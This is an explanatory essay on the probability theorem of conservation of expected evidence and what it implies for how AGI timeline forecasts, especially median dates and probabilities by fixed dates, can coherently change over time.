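# Conservation of expected evidence and predictable updating in AGI timelines

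## What does conservation of expected evidence say, and what is an AGI timeline?

Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem of probability theory about how beliefs change as evidence comes in. The probability a person gives to a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it after each possible result of the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely they think each result is. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task that people can, will first exist. The theorem comes up in a dispute about AGI forecasters who keep changing their dates.

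Suppose a forecaster expects AGI around 2045. A new model is better than she expected, so she moves her estimate to 2041. After the next two releases, she moves it to 2037 and then to 2034. A critic asks why she didn't say 2034 at the start. The advice behind this question appears in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument takes place. The entry says that if you can anticipate updating in a particular direction, "you should just go ahead and update now".

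Real forecasters do move like this. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes revised forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his middle estimate for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because of results from three newly evaluated models. By August he gave even odds that AI would make human AI researchers dispensable before 2029. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that he and all his co-authors thought this likely to happen in 2027.

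Forecasts have not all moved in the same direction, though. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, a forum post, charts the forecasts of people who had made at least two dated forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved to earlier dates. During 2025, most moved to later dates, and everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date again. The post still sides with the critic, arguing that this history gives a sense of the next update's direction and is therefore a reason to update now. Whether this follows depends on what the theorem requires, which takes a little notation to state.

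### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The prior is the credence before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence after. Both terms are relative to a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior after one model release is the prior for the next.

Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. P(H|E), the probability of H given E, is the share of E's probability in which H is true as well:

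P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses this ratio to compute posteriors, and assumes that every possible piece of evidence has a prior probability above zero, because otherwise the ratio would have no value. Since P(H and E) also equals P(E|H)P(H), the ratio can take another form, which is Bayes' rule:

P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H) / P(E)

In this form, the posterior depends on the prior and on how much more likely the evidence was under H than under the forecaster's overall view. If a strong model release was more likely if AGI is near than it was overall, seeing one raises the forecaster's credence that AGI is near.

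So far this is arithmetic about one person's probabilities at one moment. A further norm, which philosophers call conditionalization, turns it into a rule about changing one's mind. Under this norm, someone who learns E and nothing more should adopt as their new credence in H the P(H|E) they held beforehand. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for a handbook of epistemology, motivates this norm with the idea that learning should reflect our past suppositions. For example, someone who said "if the next model is strong, I will put AGI by 2035 at 50%" should put it at 50% once the strong model arrives.

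### The derivation

The proof takes three lines. H is true either together with E or without it, and never both, so the two cases add up:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The definition of conditional probability, multiplied through, gives each term on the right:

P(H and E) = P(H|E)P(E), and P(H and not E) = P(H|not E)P(not E)

Substituting these into the first line gives the theorem:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

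The left side is the prior. The right side is the average posterior, which is the sum of the two possible posteriors, each multiplied by the chance of ending up with it. The two sides are equal for the same reason that a school's pass rate is the average of its classes' pass rates, weighted by class size. Sorting the pupils into classes does not change how many of them passed. Evidence similarly sorts the possibilities into those where the release is strong and those where it is weak. Before the forecaster knows which group she is in, this sorting does not change the total probability of AGI. With more than two possible results, the sum has more terms.

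Probability textbooks know the result as a case of the law of total expectation, or law of iterated expectations. Another name comes from the theory of random sequences. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value, and a coherent person's credences in a fixed claim form one. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper that uses the property to test the reasoning of language models, writes it as

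E[Δb | prior = p] = 0, for every p from 0 to 1

where Δb is the change in belief and E[ ] here means the expected value. The formula fixes the average change at zero. It does not make up and down equally likely, and a forecaster may know perfectly well which is likelier.

### A model release as the evidence

Suppose a large AI company is about to release a model, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely to be strong or weak. After a strong release she would put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 0.5, and after a weak one at 0.3. Her credence now has to be

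0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4

Out of 100 equally likely futures, 50 contain a strong release, and 25 of those contain AGI by 2035. The other 50 contain a weak release, and 15 of those contain AGI by 2035. In total, 40 of the 100 futures contain AGI by 2035.

Suppose the release is strong and she moves from 0.4 to 0.5. The critic asks why she was not at 0.5 already, and she answers that she could have ended at 0.3 instead. The same rule applies to the next release, so her expected posterior after it must be 0.5. By chance, her estimate can move in the same direction several times in a row without her having broken the rule at any step.

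The critic would have a case if she had said 0.35 beforehand while holding the other numbers. Her expected posterior would then have been 0.4, and the theorem rules out this expected drift of 0.05. It does not determine which of her numbers is wrong. She could raise today's credence to 0.4. She could also bring her expected posterior down to 0.35, either by deciding that a strong release has only a 0.25 chance or by deciding that she would overreact to the release and that the right posteriors are 0.45 and 0.25. Updating now is the right choice if her picture of her later beliefs deserves more trust than her present credence (the idea behind the reflection principle).

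The theorem applies to a forecaster's future beliefs only if H stays the same proposition, the probabilities in the average are the forecaster's own, and the forecaster always updates by Bayes' rule.

Conservation of expected evidence holds when the average is taken using the believer's own probabilities. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), a paper in mathematical statistics, distinguishes this average from one taken using the probabilities that hold if a given hypothesis is true. Under the believer's overall probabilities, the expected credence in any hypothesis after a new observation equals the current credence. Under the probabilities that hold if a hypothesis is true, each new observation raises the credence in that hypothesis on average. In the example, 25 of the 40 futures with AGI by 2035 have a strong release, so the forecaster's average posterior within those 40 futures is 0.425,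 slightly above her prior of 0.4. In the 60 futures without AGI by then, it is about 0.383. Weighting these two averages by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.4 again. If AGI is in fact coming by 2035, someone who already knows this, much like a critic with hindsight, can predict that her credence will tend to rise, even though she has done nothing wrong.

### Yudkowsky's essay

The name "conservation of expected evidence" comes from a short 2007 essay of that title by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. It opens with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 published an attack on how the courts convicted them. The courts treated an evil life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. In prison, fear showed guilt, and calm showed that a witch was pretending to be innocent.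 Each of these arguments could seem reasonable in a single trial, where the opposite argument wasn't used, but Spee had seen enough trials to know them all.

By the theorem, the two outcomes cannot both count against her. If each possible posterior is higher than the prior, their average is too, but the theorem requires that average to equal the prior. Yudkowsky applies the same test to the wartime argument that an absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column. Anyone who held that view would also have had to treat actual sabotage as evidence against a fifth column. Someone who shortens their AGI timeline after a strong release, because progress is fast, and also after a weak one, because the companies must be holding back their best systems, makes the same mistake as Spee's judges. Writing down both posteriors before the release exposes the mistake, and Yudkowsky gives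 this as the reason scientists record their predictions in advance.

The essay's other main point concerns size. Rearranging the theorem gives

P(E) × (rise after E) = P(not E) × (fall after not E)

so a likely small move one way has to balance an unlikely large move the other way. Say a researcher has a credence of 0.95 in a theory and expects it to pass a test with probability 0.96. If a pass would lift the credence to 0.98, a failure has to drop it to 0.23. That is 3 points up against 72 points down.

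The same balance applies to surprising news about AI. Lifland and colleagues were reacting to an estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. Suppose news with a 4% chance of arriving would raise some credence by 48 percentage points. If it doesn't arrive (a 96% chance), that credence should fall by 2 points. A forecaster who makes the large increases but skips the small decreases will drift upward. The decreases are easy to skip because people rarely report that an acceleration did not happen.

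Yudkowsky concludes from the balance that one can seek evidence only "to test a theory, not to confirm it". Whatever experiment a person chooses and however cleverly they interpret the results, they should not expect to end up more confident, on average, in a fixed proposition. He adds that expecting evidence should not by itself shift a belief. The wiki's advice to update now is consistent with this, because it is for someone who expects a net change in their credence, and whose credences therefore already conflict. A coherent forecaster expects no net change and so has no reason to update early.

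### What a timeline contains

People usually quote a timeline as one date, as the forecaster did with 2045. That date summarizes a probability distribution, which spreads the forecaster's credence over all the dates when AGI might first exist. The invented distribution below uses only five possible years and matches the 0.4 from the worked example.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability of that year | Probability by the end of that year |
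|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2035 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2040 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2060 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2100 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the probability by a date, which is the credence that AGI arrives on or before that date. The median date is when this column reaches one half, here 2040. The mean date is the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, here 2055, which is later than the median because of the long tail. If the last row were 2200 instead of 2100, the mean would rise to 2075 while the median stayed at 2040. If it were "never", there would be no mean date. The theorem as derived above applies to any single entry in the last column, because each is the probability of a fixed proposition, such as "AGI by the end of 2035".

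Published timelines are at least as lopsided as this one. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put his median for the full automation of coding at mid 2032, with a 10% chance by mid 2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. In the same post, Kokotajlo kept the median from the group's model but widened the distribution on both sides, which changed his probabilities by particular dates. Other forecasters give a probability by a date instead of a median. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports a credence in the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 that had risen from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

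Definitions of AGI differ, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* warns that individual forecasters also change definitions from one forecast to the next.

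The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term for this reason and forecasts narrower milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's model, an AC working alone must match the output of the company's human coders working without AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A SAR must meet the AC standard and match the top human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

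Even with milestones this specific, what is being forecast can change. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they had not been clear about whether they were forecasting when a milestone would actually arrive or when it would arrive if only technical limits delayed it. From August 2026 they forecast the second date. A forecaster who switches from the first to the second can report an earlier date without learning anything new about AI.

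## Can a coherent forecaster know in advance which way a belief will move?

Yes, a coherent forecaster can be almost certain which way her belief will move. The theorem requires only that the probability-weighted average of her possible later credences equal her current credence, so an improbable large fall can offset a probable small rise. Her credence will then probably rise, even though its expected change is zero.

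Many people remember the rule in a stronger form that ignores the sizes of the moves. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a post about recent shifts in AGI dates, the forecasting company FutureSearch writes that "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." (A Bayesian updates by Bayes' rule.) Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint about the forecasting site Metaculus, although his 2007 essay states the rule correctly.

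Scott Alexander started from the stronger form in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about forecasts of the war in Ukraine. The forecast probability that Russia would take Kyiv by April had gone from 69% to 14% in two weeks, falling almost every day. He reasoned that if a stock fell twenty days in a row, someone should notice by the tenth day and bet on further falls, which would stop the decline. He wondered whether the forecasters were too slow to change their minds, or whether Ukrainian propaganda was swaying them a little more each day. A reader then pointed out that a good forecast can decline like this, and Alexander added the correction to his post.

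The reader's example was a forecast of whether a single nucleus of radioactive iodine-131 will decay by a deadline. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so sixteen days before the deadline the probability is 75%. The nucleus has a 92% chance of surviving the next day, which would lower the probability to about 72.7% because one day fewer remains. It has an 8% chance of decaying, which would raise the probability to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the fall of 2.3 points and the rise of 25 points cancel out. Someone who bets against decay every day will therefore usually win a little but make nothing on average. Alexander's comparison with the stock fails because traders can profit from an expected change in price, but not from a likely direction alone.

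The Kyiv forecast also had a deadline, so part of its decline can be explained by the shrinking time left, without assuming a mistake. The same effect can lower the probability of AGI by a fixed year.

### Small likely moves and large unlikely ones

A counterexample that needs almost no arithmetic comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). A reader is 99% sure that Trump won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise to 100%. She still can't raise it now, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero:

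0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

If she moved to 100% in advance, she would be claiming certainty about a result she hasn't read yet.

The newspaper settles everything at once, but in Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), the evidence comes in small pieces. Someone mostly believes a universal law, which a single counterexample would refute. Each time she looks and finds no counterexample, she becomes slightly more confident. If her credence in the law is 0.9, and each observation would have a 10% chance of revealing a counterexample if the law were false, then the next observation has a 1% chance of dropping her credence to zero and a 99% chance of raising it to about 0.909. Demski points out that she can be as confident of the increase as she is of the law, since a true law has no counterexamples.

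Demski accepts that the popular version is often approximately true. It is exactly true when the credence starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

Greg Lewis, whose discussion of this point Carlsmith credits along with Demski's, takes a less extreme case. In January 2022, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the French presidential election. If the next relevant piece of news is good for Macron, she will go up to 63%. If it is bad, it will surprise her more, and she will go down to 54%. For these numbers to fit together, good news must be twice as likely as bad:

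2/3 × 63% + 1/3 × 54% = 60%

Even though she expected the good news, its arrival still adds another three points to her estimate. Lewis argues that she had counted only the fact that good news was likely, and that when it arrives she can also rule out the futures in which it didn't.

The same thing can happen with later pieces of news. Suppose each piece is as informative as the first, and the pieces are independent given the winner. Then there is about a 30% chance of three good pieces in a row, which would take the forecast from 60% to 63%, 66% and then 69%. The chance of three bad pieces in a row is only about 4%. Each step is the correct size, even though an onlooker who saw the forecast climb three times might well accuse the forecaster of updating too slowly.

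### Lewis's skew argument

Lewis's general argument starts from the point when the forecaster knows the answer. A forecaster at 60% must expect to finish at 100% with probability 0.6 and at 0% with probability 0.4, so her credence is more likely to end up higher than lower. Lewis argues that if she expects to be better informed later, the same is true of the shorter steps along the way: a credence above 50% is more likely to rise than fall, and the reverse holds below 50%. The distribution of possible later credences is skewed, with a long tail on the side of the larger, less likely moves.

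For a single piece of evidence, this tendency can be very slight. Suppose a poll points to the true winner 60% of the time, whoever the winner is. A forecaster at 60% on Macron should expect the poll to favor him with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

which is barely better than a coin toss. In general, if her credence is p and the evidence points the right way with probability s in either case, the chance that it raises her credence is

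1/2 + (2p − 1)(2s − 1)/2

With conclusive evidence (s = 1), this equals p, as in the newspaper example. As the evidence gets weaker, it falls toward one half. In Lewis's French example, the odds of a rise are much higher, at two to one, because the possible fall is twice the size of the possible rise.

Lewis concludes that rational forecasts need not look like a symmetric random walk, in which each step is as likely to go up as to go down by the same amount. He expects that pattern only in special circumstances, such as when the forecaster's probability is close to 50%. Changes in estimates of quantities can be skewed too. The estimated value of a young start-up will probably fall, because most start-ups fail, but it will rise enormously if the start-up is one of the few that succeed.

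A related mistake is to treat someone as a better forecaster because the crowd keeps moving toward them. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd's forecast is 90%. The crowd is well calibrated, and nine of the ten events happen. Another forecaster knows no more than the crowd but is overconfident and answers 99% every time. As evidence comes in, the crowd moves toward this person on nine of the ten questions, which makes them look like the better forecaster.

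The overconfident forecaster still scores worse than the crowd. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the event happening and not happening, so a lower score is better. The crowd averages 0.180 and the overconfident forecaster 0.196. The overconfident forecaster did better by about 0.02 on each of the nine events that happened, but worse by 0.34 on the tenth, which didn't. People who gave early AGI dates and have watched others move closer to them could be in the same position, and the movement alone can't rule that out.

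### The river with a possible waterfall

Lewis's tendency has exceptions, and Carlsmith describes one that he credits to the AI risk researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after a mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign after a mile, which would raise her risk to 10%. Otherwise, it will fall to zero. The average is still 8%, but she will probably become more worried about dying, even though she thinks it is unlikely.

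This works because she learns whether there is a waterfall before she can learn anything about its size. If she could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, she would more likely become less worried at that point, as Lewis's tendency suggests.

A forecaster who doubts that AGI is near can coherently expect to doubt it less for a while. Suppose she thinks that AGI by 2030 requires a huge expansion of data centers, which is 80% likely to go ahead, and that if it does, AGI by 2030 has a 25% chance. Her credence is 20% now. It will probably rise to 25% when the expansion goes ahead, but it would fall to zero if the expansion failed. The expansion can add only five points, so if she ends up at 60%, she must have learned something else, or one of her original numbers was wrong.

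### How large a move can she expect?

Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, proves that a forecaster who updates at separate moments cannot be certain that her credence will at some point be higher than it is now, or that it will at some point be lower. Suppose her credence is 0.4 and she is certain it will exceed 0.4 at some point. She could then plan to stop at the first moment this happens, and her average credence at that moment would be above 0.4. But the optional stopping theorem implies that the average must still be 0.4, even if she chooses when to stop.

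Evidence that arrives continuously allows an exception, which Pruss takes from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable installer will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., and the customer thinks morning and afternoon are equally likely. However early he comes, there will be a moment after 8 when he has not come yet. At that moment, the customer has ruled out only part of the morning, so her credence that he will come in the afternoon has gone up. She can be certain of this increase in advance, though it may be tiny and last only an instant.

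The limit on the size of updates is more useful for judging AGI forecasts. If a coherent forecaster has credence p in a claim, the probability that her credence will ever reach a higher level q is at most p/q. As Carlsmith notes, she should therefore give at most a 50% chance to her credence ever doubling and at most a 10% chance to it ever growing tenfold.

Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, gives an elementary proof. Let H be the claim, and let F be the event that her credence in H reaches q or more at some later time. Sort the futures in F according to the evidence she has at the first moment when this happens. Within each group, her credence in H is at least q. Because she updates by Bayes' rule, this means that H has at least a share q of the group's present probability. The groups do not overlap, since each future has only one first moment, so the same holds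 for F as a whole:

P(H|F) ≥ q

The futures in which both H and F happen are among those in which H happens, so

p = P(H) ≥ P(H and F) = P(H|F)P(F) ≥ q × P(F)

Dividing by q gives the limit:

P(F) ≤ p/q

The proof doesn't depend on how many updates the forecaster makes, how far ahead she looks or whether the pieces of evidence are independent. The result is a special case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The inequality covers any sequence that never goes below zero and whose expected next value is never above its present one. *Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) shows that the limit on the chance of reaching a given level is tighter if the sequence tends to jump past that level. For example, if a forecaster at 10% would be at 80% on average when she first reached 50% or more, her chance of getting there is at most 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%.

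Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, derives a related result from a series of imagined bets. In a betting market on a party's nomination, a contract on a candidate pays 100 if that candidate wins. A trader buys one contract on each candidate whose price climbs to b. Exactly one of these contracts will pay out, and at fair prices the trader breaks even on average, so the expected number of purchases is 100/b. For the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, the formula predicts that five candidates would reach a price of 20. Five did, and four of them lost. It also predicts that six would reach 16.6, but nine did. Aldous concludes that the many rises and falls were about what one should expect in a race that starts without a clear favorite.

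A similar limit applies to falls in credence. Pruss (2016), in *Being Sure and Being Confident That You Won't Lose Confidence*, proves that the probability of a credence p ever dropping below a lower level q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q). For someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2040, the chance of ever dropping below 50% is at most 10%. The limit is weak for low credences. A forecaster at 10% can coherently assign a probability of almost 95% to dropping below 5% at some point, but at most 50% to ever reaching 20%.

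### What a move from 10% to 50% shows

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 10%. By her own probabilities, her chance of ever reaching 50% is at most

0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

If a coherent forecaster has 10% credence in AGI by 2030, the probability that her credence will at some point reach 50% is exactly 20%, provided she will eventually learn the answer and her credence cannot jump past 50% on the way up. Out of 100 equally likely futures, her credence reaches 50% in 20. AGI arrives by 2030 in ten of those, while in the other ten it doesn't and her credence falls to zero.

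A forecaster whose credence in AGI by 2030 is 10% should think she has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%, so getting there would be a mild surprise. It wouldn't prove that 10% was the wrong credence for the evidence she had. If AGI is coming by 2030, her credence has to pass 50% at some point on its way to 100%, however reasonable her starting point was. Her move would also be only weak support for anyone who said 50% all along, since they may have had no better evidence than she did.

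The move counts against her to some extent. A coherent forecaster makes this kind of move at most 20% of the time. If forecasters who habitually start too low make it 60% of the time, seeing it once should at least triple an observer's odds that she is one of them. The final odds also depend on how common such forecasters are.

When a credence rises, the ratio of the new value to the old matters more than the difference in percentage points. Redwood Research nearly doubled its credence that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028. This is unremarkable by that standard, because a coherent forecaster could have given such a rise a slightly better than even chance. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 10% should have thought that rise at most 1% likely, so it is much stronger evidence that the original number was too low.

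Repeated swings also become improbable. Davis shows that the upper limits on the probabilities of successive moves multiply. The probability that a credence of 20% rises to 30%, falls back to 20% and rises to 30% again is at most 2/3 × 7/8 × 2/3, or about 39%. One such reversal is therefore no cause for suspicion, but ten full swings up and down would have a probability below half a percent.

All these limits assume that the forecaster's first number was a considered credence and that she changed it only because of new evidence. Carlsmith gives an example where this assumption fails. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato answers one in 10^50 and, a second later, one in 10^40. Under the limit, such an increase has at most a one in ten billion chance of happening, but the obvious explanation is that the person hadn't thought about the first number.

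Carlsmith's own forecast was a more serious case. In 2021, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He should have thought an increase that large was less than 50% likely, but the fact that it happened proves little by itself, and he allows that new evidence might have justified it. But he had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be developed by 2070, so his forecast implied a risk of only about 8% if it was. When he imagined actually facing such AI, he expected to be far more worried than that.

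## Which figures in an AGI timeline can drift without any mistake?

Carlsmith forecast the probability of an event by a fixed date, and conservation of expected evidence applies directly to such forecasts. But public debate about AGI mostly follows median dates. A coherent forecaster can expect her median to move on average, sometimes by decades. She can also expect changes in her most likely date, the number of years she thinks remain and her log-odds (a rescaled probability, explained below). Of the commonly quoted figures, the rule covers only the probability by a fixed date and the mean date.

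### Why the rule covers means but not medians

Before a model release, a coherent forecaster's whole distribution equals the weighted average of the distributions she might hold afterwards. The first worked example showed this for AGI by 2035, and the same calculation works for every other year. Foster and Stine (2021) describe the general case in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*. For ideal forecasts, the share of the distribution below a fixed threshold is a martingale. If the forecast is of AGI's arrival date and the threshold is the end of 2035, that share is the probability of AGI by 2035. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends the idea from single thresholds to entire distributions.

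The forecaster gets the same mean date whether she averages her possible later distributions and takes the mean of the result, or takes the mean of each distribution and averages those. *Bayesian Quantile Estimation and Regression with Martingale Posteriors* (2024) traces the mean's martingale property to this linearity. Other summaries lack it, so the median of an average distribution, for example, may not equal the average of the medians.

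The gap between two median dates can also differ from the median gap, as a commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, pointed out. Suppose there are three equally likely futures. Two milestones arrive in 2028 and 2038 in the first, 2030 and 2031 in the second, and 2035 and 2036 in the third. The median dates are 2030 and 2036, six years apart, yet the median gap is one year. The mean dates are 2031 and 2035, four years apart, which matches the mean gap.

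### A year without AGI

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard rate is 5% every year, and during the first year she learns only whether AGI has arrived.

| Figure | Now | After year 1, no AGI (95%) | After year 1, AGI (5%) | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by year 20 | 64.2% | 62.3% | 100% | 64.2% |
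| Mean date | year 20 | year 21 | year 1 | year 20 |
| Median date | year 14 | year 15 | year 1 | year 14.3 |
| Most likely date | year 1 | year 2 | year 1 | year 1.95 |
| Mean years remaining | 20 | 20 | 0 | 19 |

The first two figures balance. Her mean date will almost certainly get a year later, but there is a small chance that it will get 19 years earlier:

0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 1 = 20

The same sum for the median gives

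0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 1 = 14.3

so she expects her median to move later by about a third of a year, and she is right to expect it. Her most likely date moves even more predictably. With a constant hazard, the most likely single year is always the next one, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived sooner. The years remaining fall by one on average because a year has passed. In the 95% of futures without AGI, though, they don't fall at all.

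### A median that will probably fall

In the first example, the expected drift was small and toward later dates, but it can also be large and toward earlier ones. Another invented forecaster thinks AGI will arrive in either year 10 (40%) or year 40 (60%), perhaps because she is unsure whether current methods are enough. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the next model release will be strong. A strong release would raise her credence in year 10 to 52%, and a weak one would lower it to 4%.

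| Figure | Now | After a strong release (75%) | After a weak release (25%) | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by year 10 | 40% | 52% | 4% | 40% |
| Mean date | year 28 | year 24.4 | year 38.8 | year 28 |
| Median date | year 40 | year 10 | year 40 | year 17.5 |

She is coherent, and there is a 75% chance that her median will drop by 30 years. She already expects this drop, so critics would be wrong to say afterward that she didn't see it coming. She hasn't moved her median to year 10 in advance because that would require a credence of at least 50% in the early date, and she has only 40%.

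Her median jumps because her distribution has nothing between years 10 and 40, so raising her credence in the early date by 12 percentage points is enough to move the median across that gap. A weak release would lower that credence by 36 points but leave the median unchanged, so someone who follows only her median would miss the change. Across many forecasters like her, a chart of medians would show large moves toward earlier dates and none toward later ones, even though the expected change in each forecaster's credence was zero.

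*Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching* (Kolotilin and Wolitzky, 2024) gives the limits on this kind of drift in the median. The chance that the median after some piece of evidence will be year x or earlier is at most twice the present probability of AGI by year x. This is the p/q limit from the previous section with q set to one half, since the median is at or before year x when the probability by year x is at least 50%. For the forecaster in the example, the limit is 2 × 40% = 80%, close to her actual 75%. There is also a lower limit. If she gave AGI by year x a probability of 80%, her later median would have at least a 60% chance of being year x or earlier. The paper proves that any distribution of later medians between the two limits can come from coherent updating on some possible evidence.

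A coherent forecaster can therefore be almost certain that her median will get earlier. Suppose AGI will arrive in one of the next twenty years, and she gives each of the first ten a 5.1% chance and each of the last ten a 4.9% chance. Her median is year 10. She is about to learn that the right year is one of two years, ten years apart. If they are years 3 and 13, she will give year 3 a 51% chance, and it will become her median. The earlier year of any other pair would become her median in the same way, so her median has a 90% chance of getting earlier and no chance of getting later. Real evidence is never this neat, but the example shows that a median moving in a very predictable direction is not enough to prove that a forecaster made a mistake.

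A critic can use this limit to check a forecaster's original distribution. The forecaster from the start of this report, who moved her median from 2045 to 2034 in three steps, must have held some credence in AGI by 2034 when her median was still 2045. If that credence was 30%, she could have given the move up to a 60% chance. If it was 5%, she could have given it at most a 10% chance, and her original distribution looks much worse.

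The median can move earlier while the probability of early arrival falls. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared their 2023 survey of AI researchers with one from 2016. In the later survey, the date by which full automation of labor had a 50% chance was earlier, but the date for a 10% chance was later.

### Why people seldom use the mean

The rule covers the mean date, but many people think AGI may never arrive, and even a small chance of this leaves them without a mean date to publish. The short forum note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* guesses that most people who give a single number mean the median. Forecasters could publish the mean over only those futures in which AGI arrives, but then the rule holds only within those futures. News that makes "never" more likely could shift this mean in a predictable direction.

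Even when "never" is excluded, a few very late dates can pull a mean far above the median. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked several groups of experts when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The groups' median answers lay between 2040 and 2050, but their mean answers ran from the 2070s to the 2090s. Some people gave dates centuries away, and nobody could offset those with a date in the past. These means are taken over people rather than over one person's probabilities, but a long tail affects both in the same way.

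The probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2035, has neither problem. "Never" counts as "not by 2035", and the probability is the same whether the late part of the distribution ends in 2100 or 3000.

### Log-odds and uncertainty

The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Forecasters like log-odds because Bayes' rule then becomes addition: evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 1 to the base-10 log-odds, whatever the starting point. But log-odds are not a martingale, as a commenter showed under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post about Metaculus forecasts.

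Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 10% and expects to be at either 19% or 1% next year, with equal chances. The two possible values average 10%, so she expects no change in her probability on average. Her base-10 log-odds are −0.95 now and will be either −0.63 or −2.00, which average −1.31, equivalent to a probability of less than 5%. An analyst who plotted her log-odds might conclude that she expects evidence against AGI, when she expects no net evidence either way. For small changes, log-odds drift down on average when the probability is below one half and up when it is above.

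A forecaster's uncertainty can drift too. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should on average narrow its forecast for the Automated Coder, but could easily widen it. If the milestone comes to seem further away, the remaining probability spreads over more years. A forecaster who moves to a later date and becomes less sure of it may therefore be responding correctly to a single piece of news.

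### "AGI is always N years away"

With a constant hazard rate, a coherent forecaster should report the same wait for as long as AGI fails to arrive. In the first example, the forecaster's median was 14 years away at the start and still 14 years away a year later. Critics of AGI forecasting often observe that AGI has been twenty years away for decades, but a constant hazard rate would produce the same pattern. With any other distribution, a year without AGI changes the expected wait, as a commenter noted on another forum post, *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise*.

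The wait can even grow. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard rate is either 10% or 1% a year and finds the two equally plausible. Her median is year 18. If ten years pass without AGI, the lower rate looks more plausible, because the chance of that was 90% under the lower rate and only 35% under the higher one. Her credence in the higher rate falls from 50% to 28%, and her median moves to year 48, which is now 38 years away. She has made no mistake, and the wait has grown without any bad news about AI research beyond the absence of AGI.

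*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), uses this kind of reasoning to forecast AGI. It treats years of effort, researchers' time and computing power as trials that might have produced AGI, and updates on none having done so by the end of 2020. The most sophisticated version of the forecast starts with several distributions and gives less weight to those that made AGI by that date more likely. The report's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave chances from 1% to 18%.

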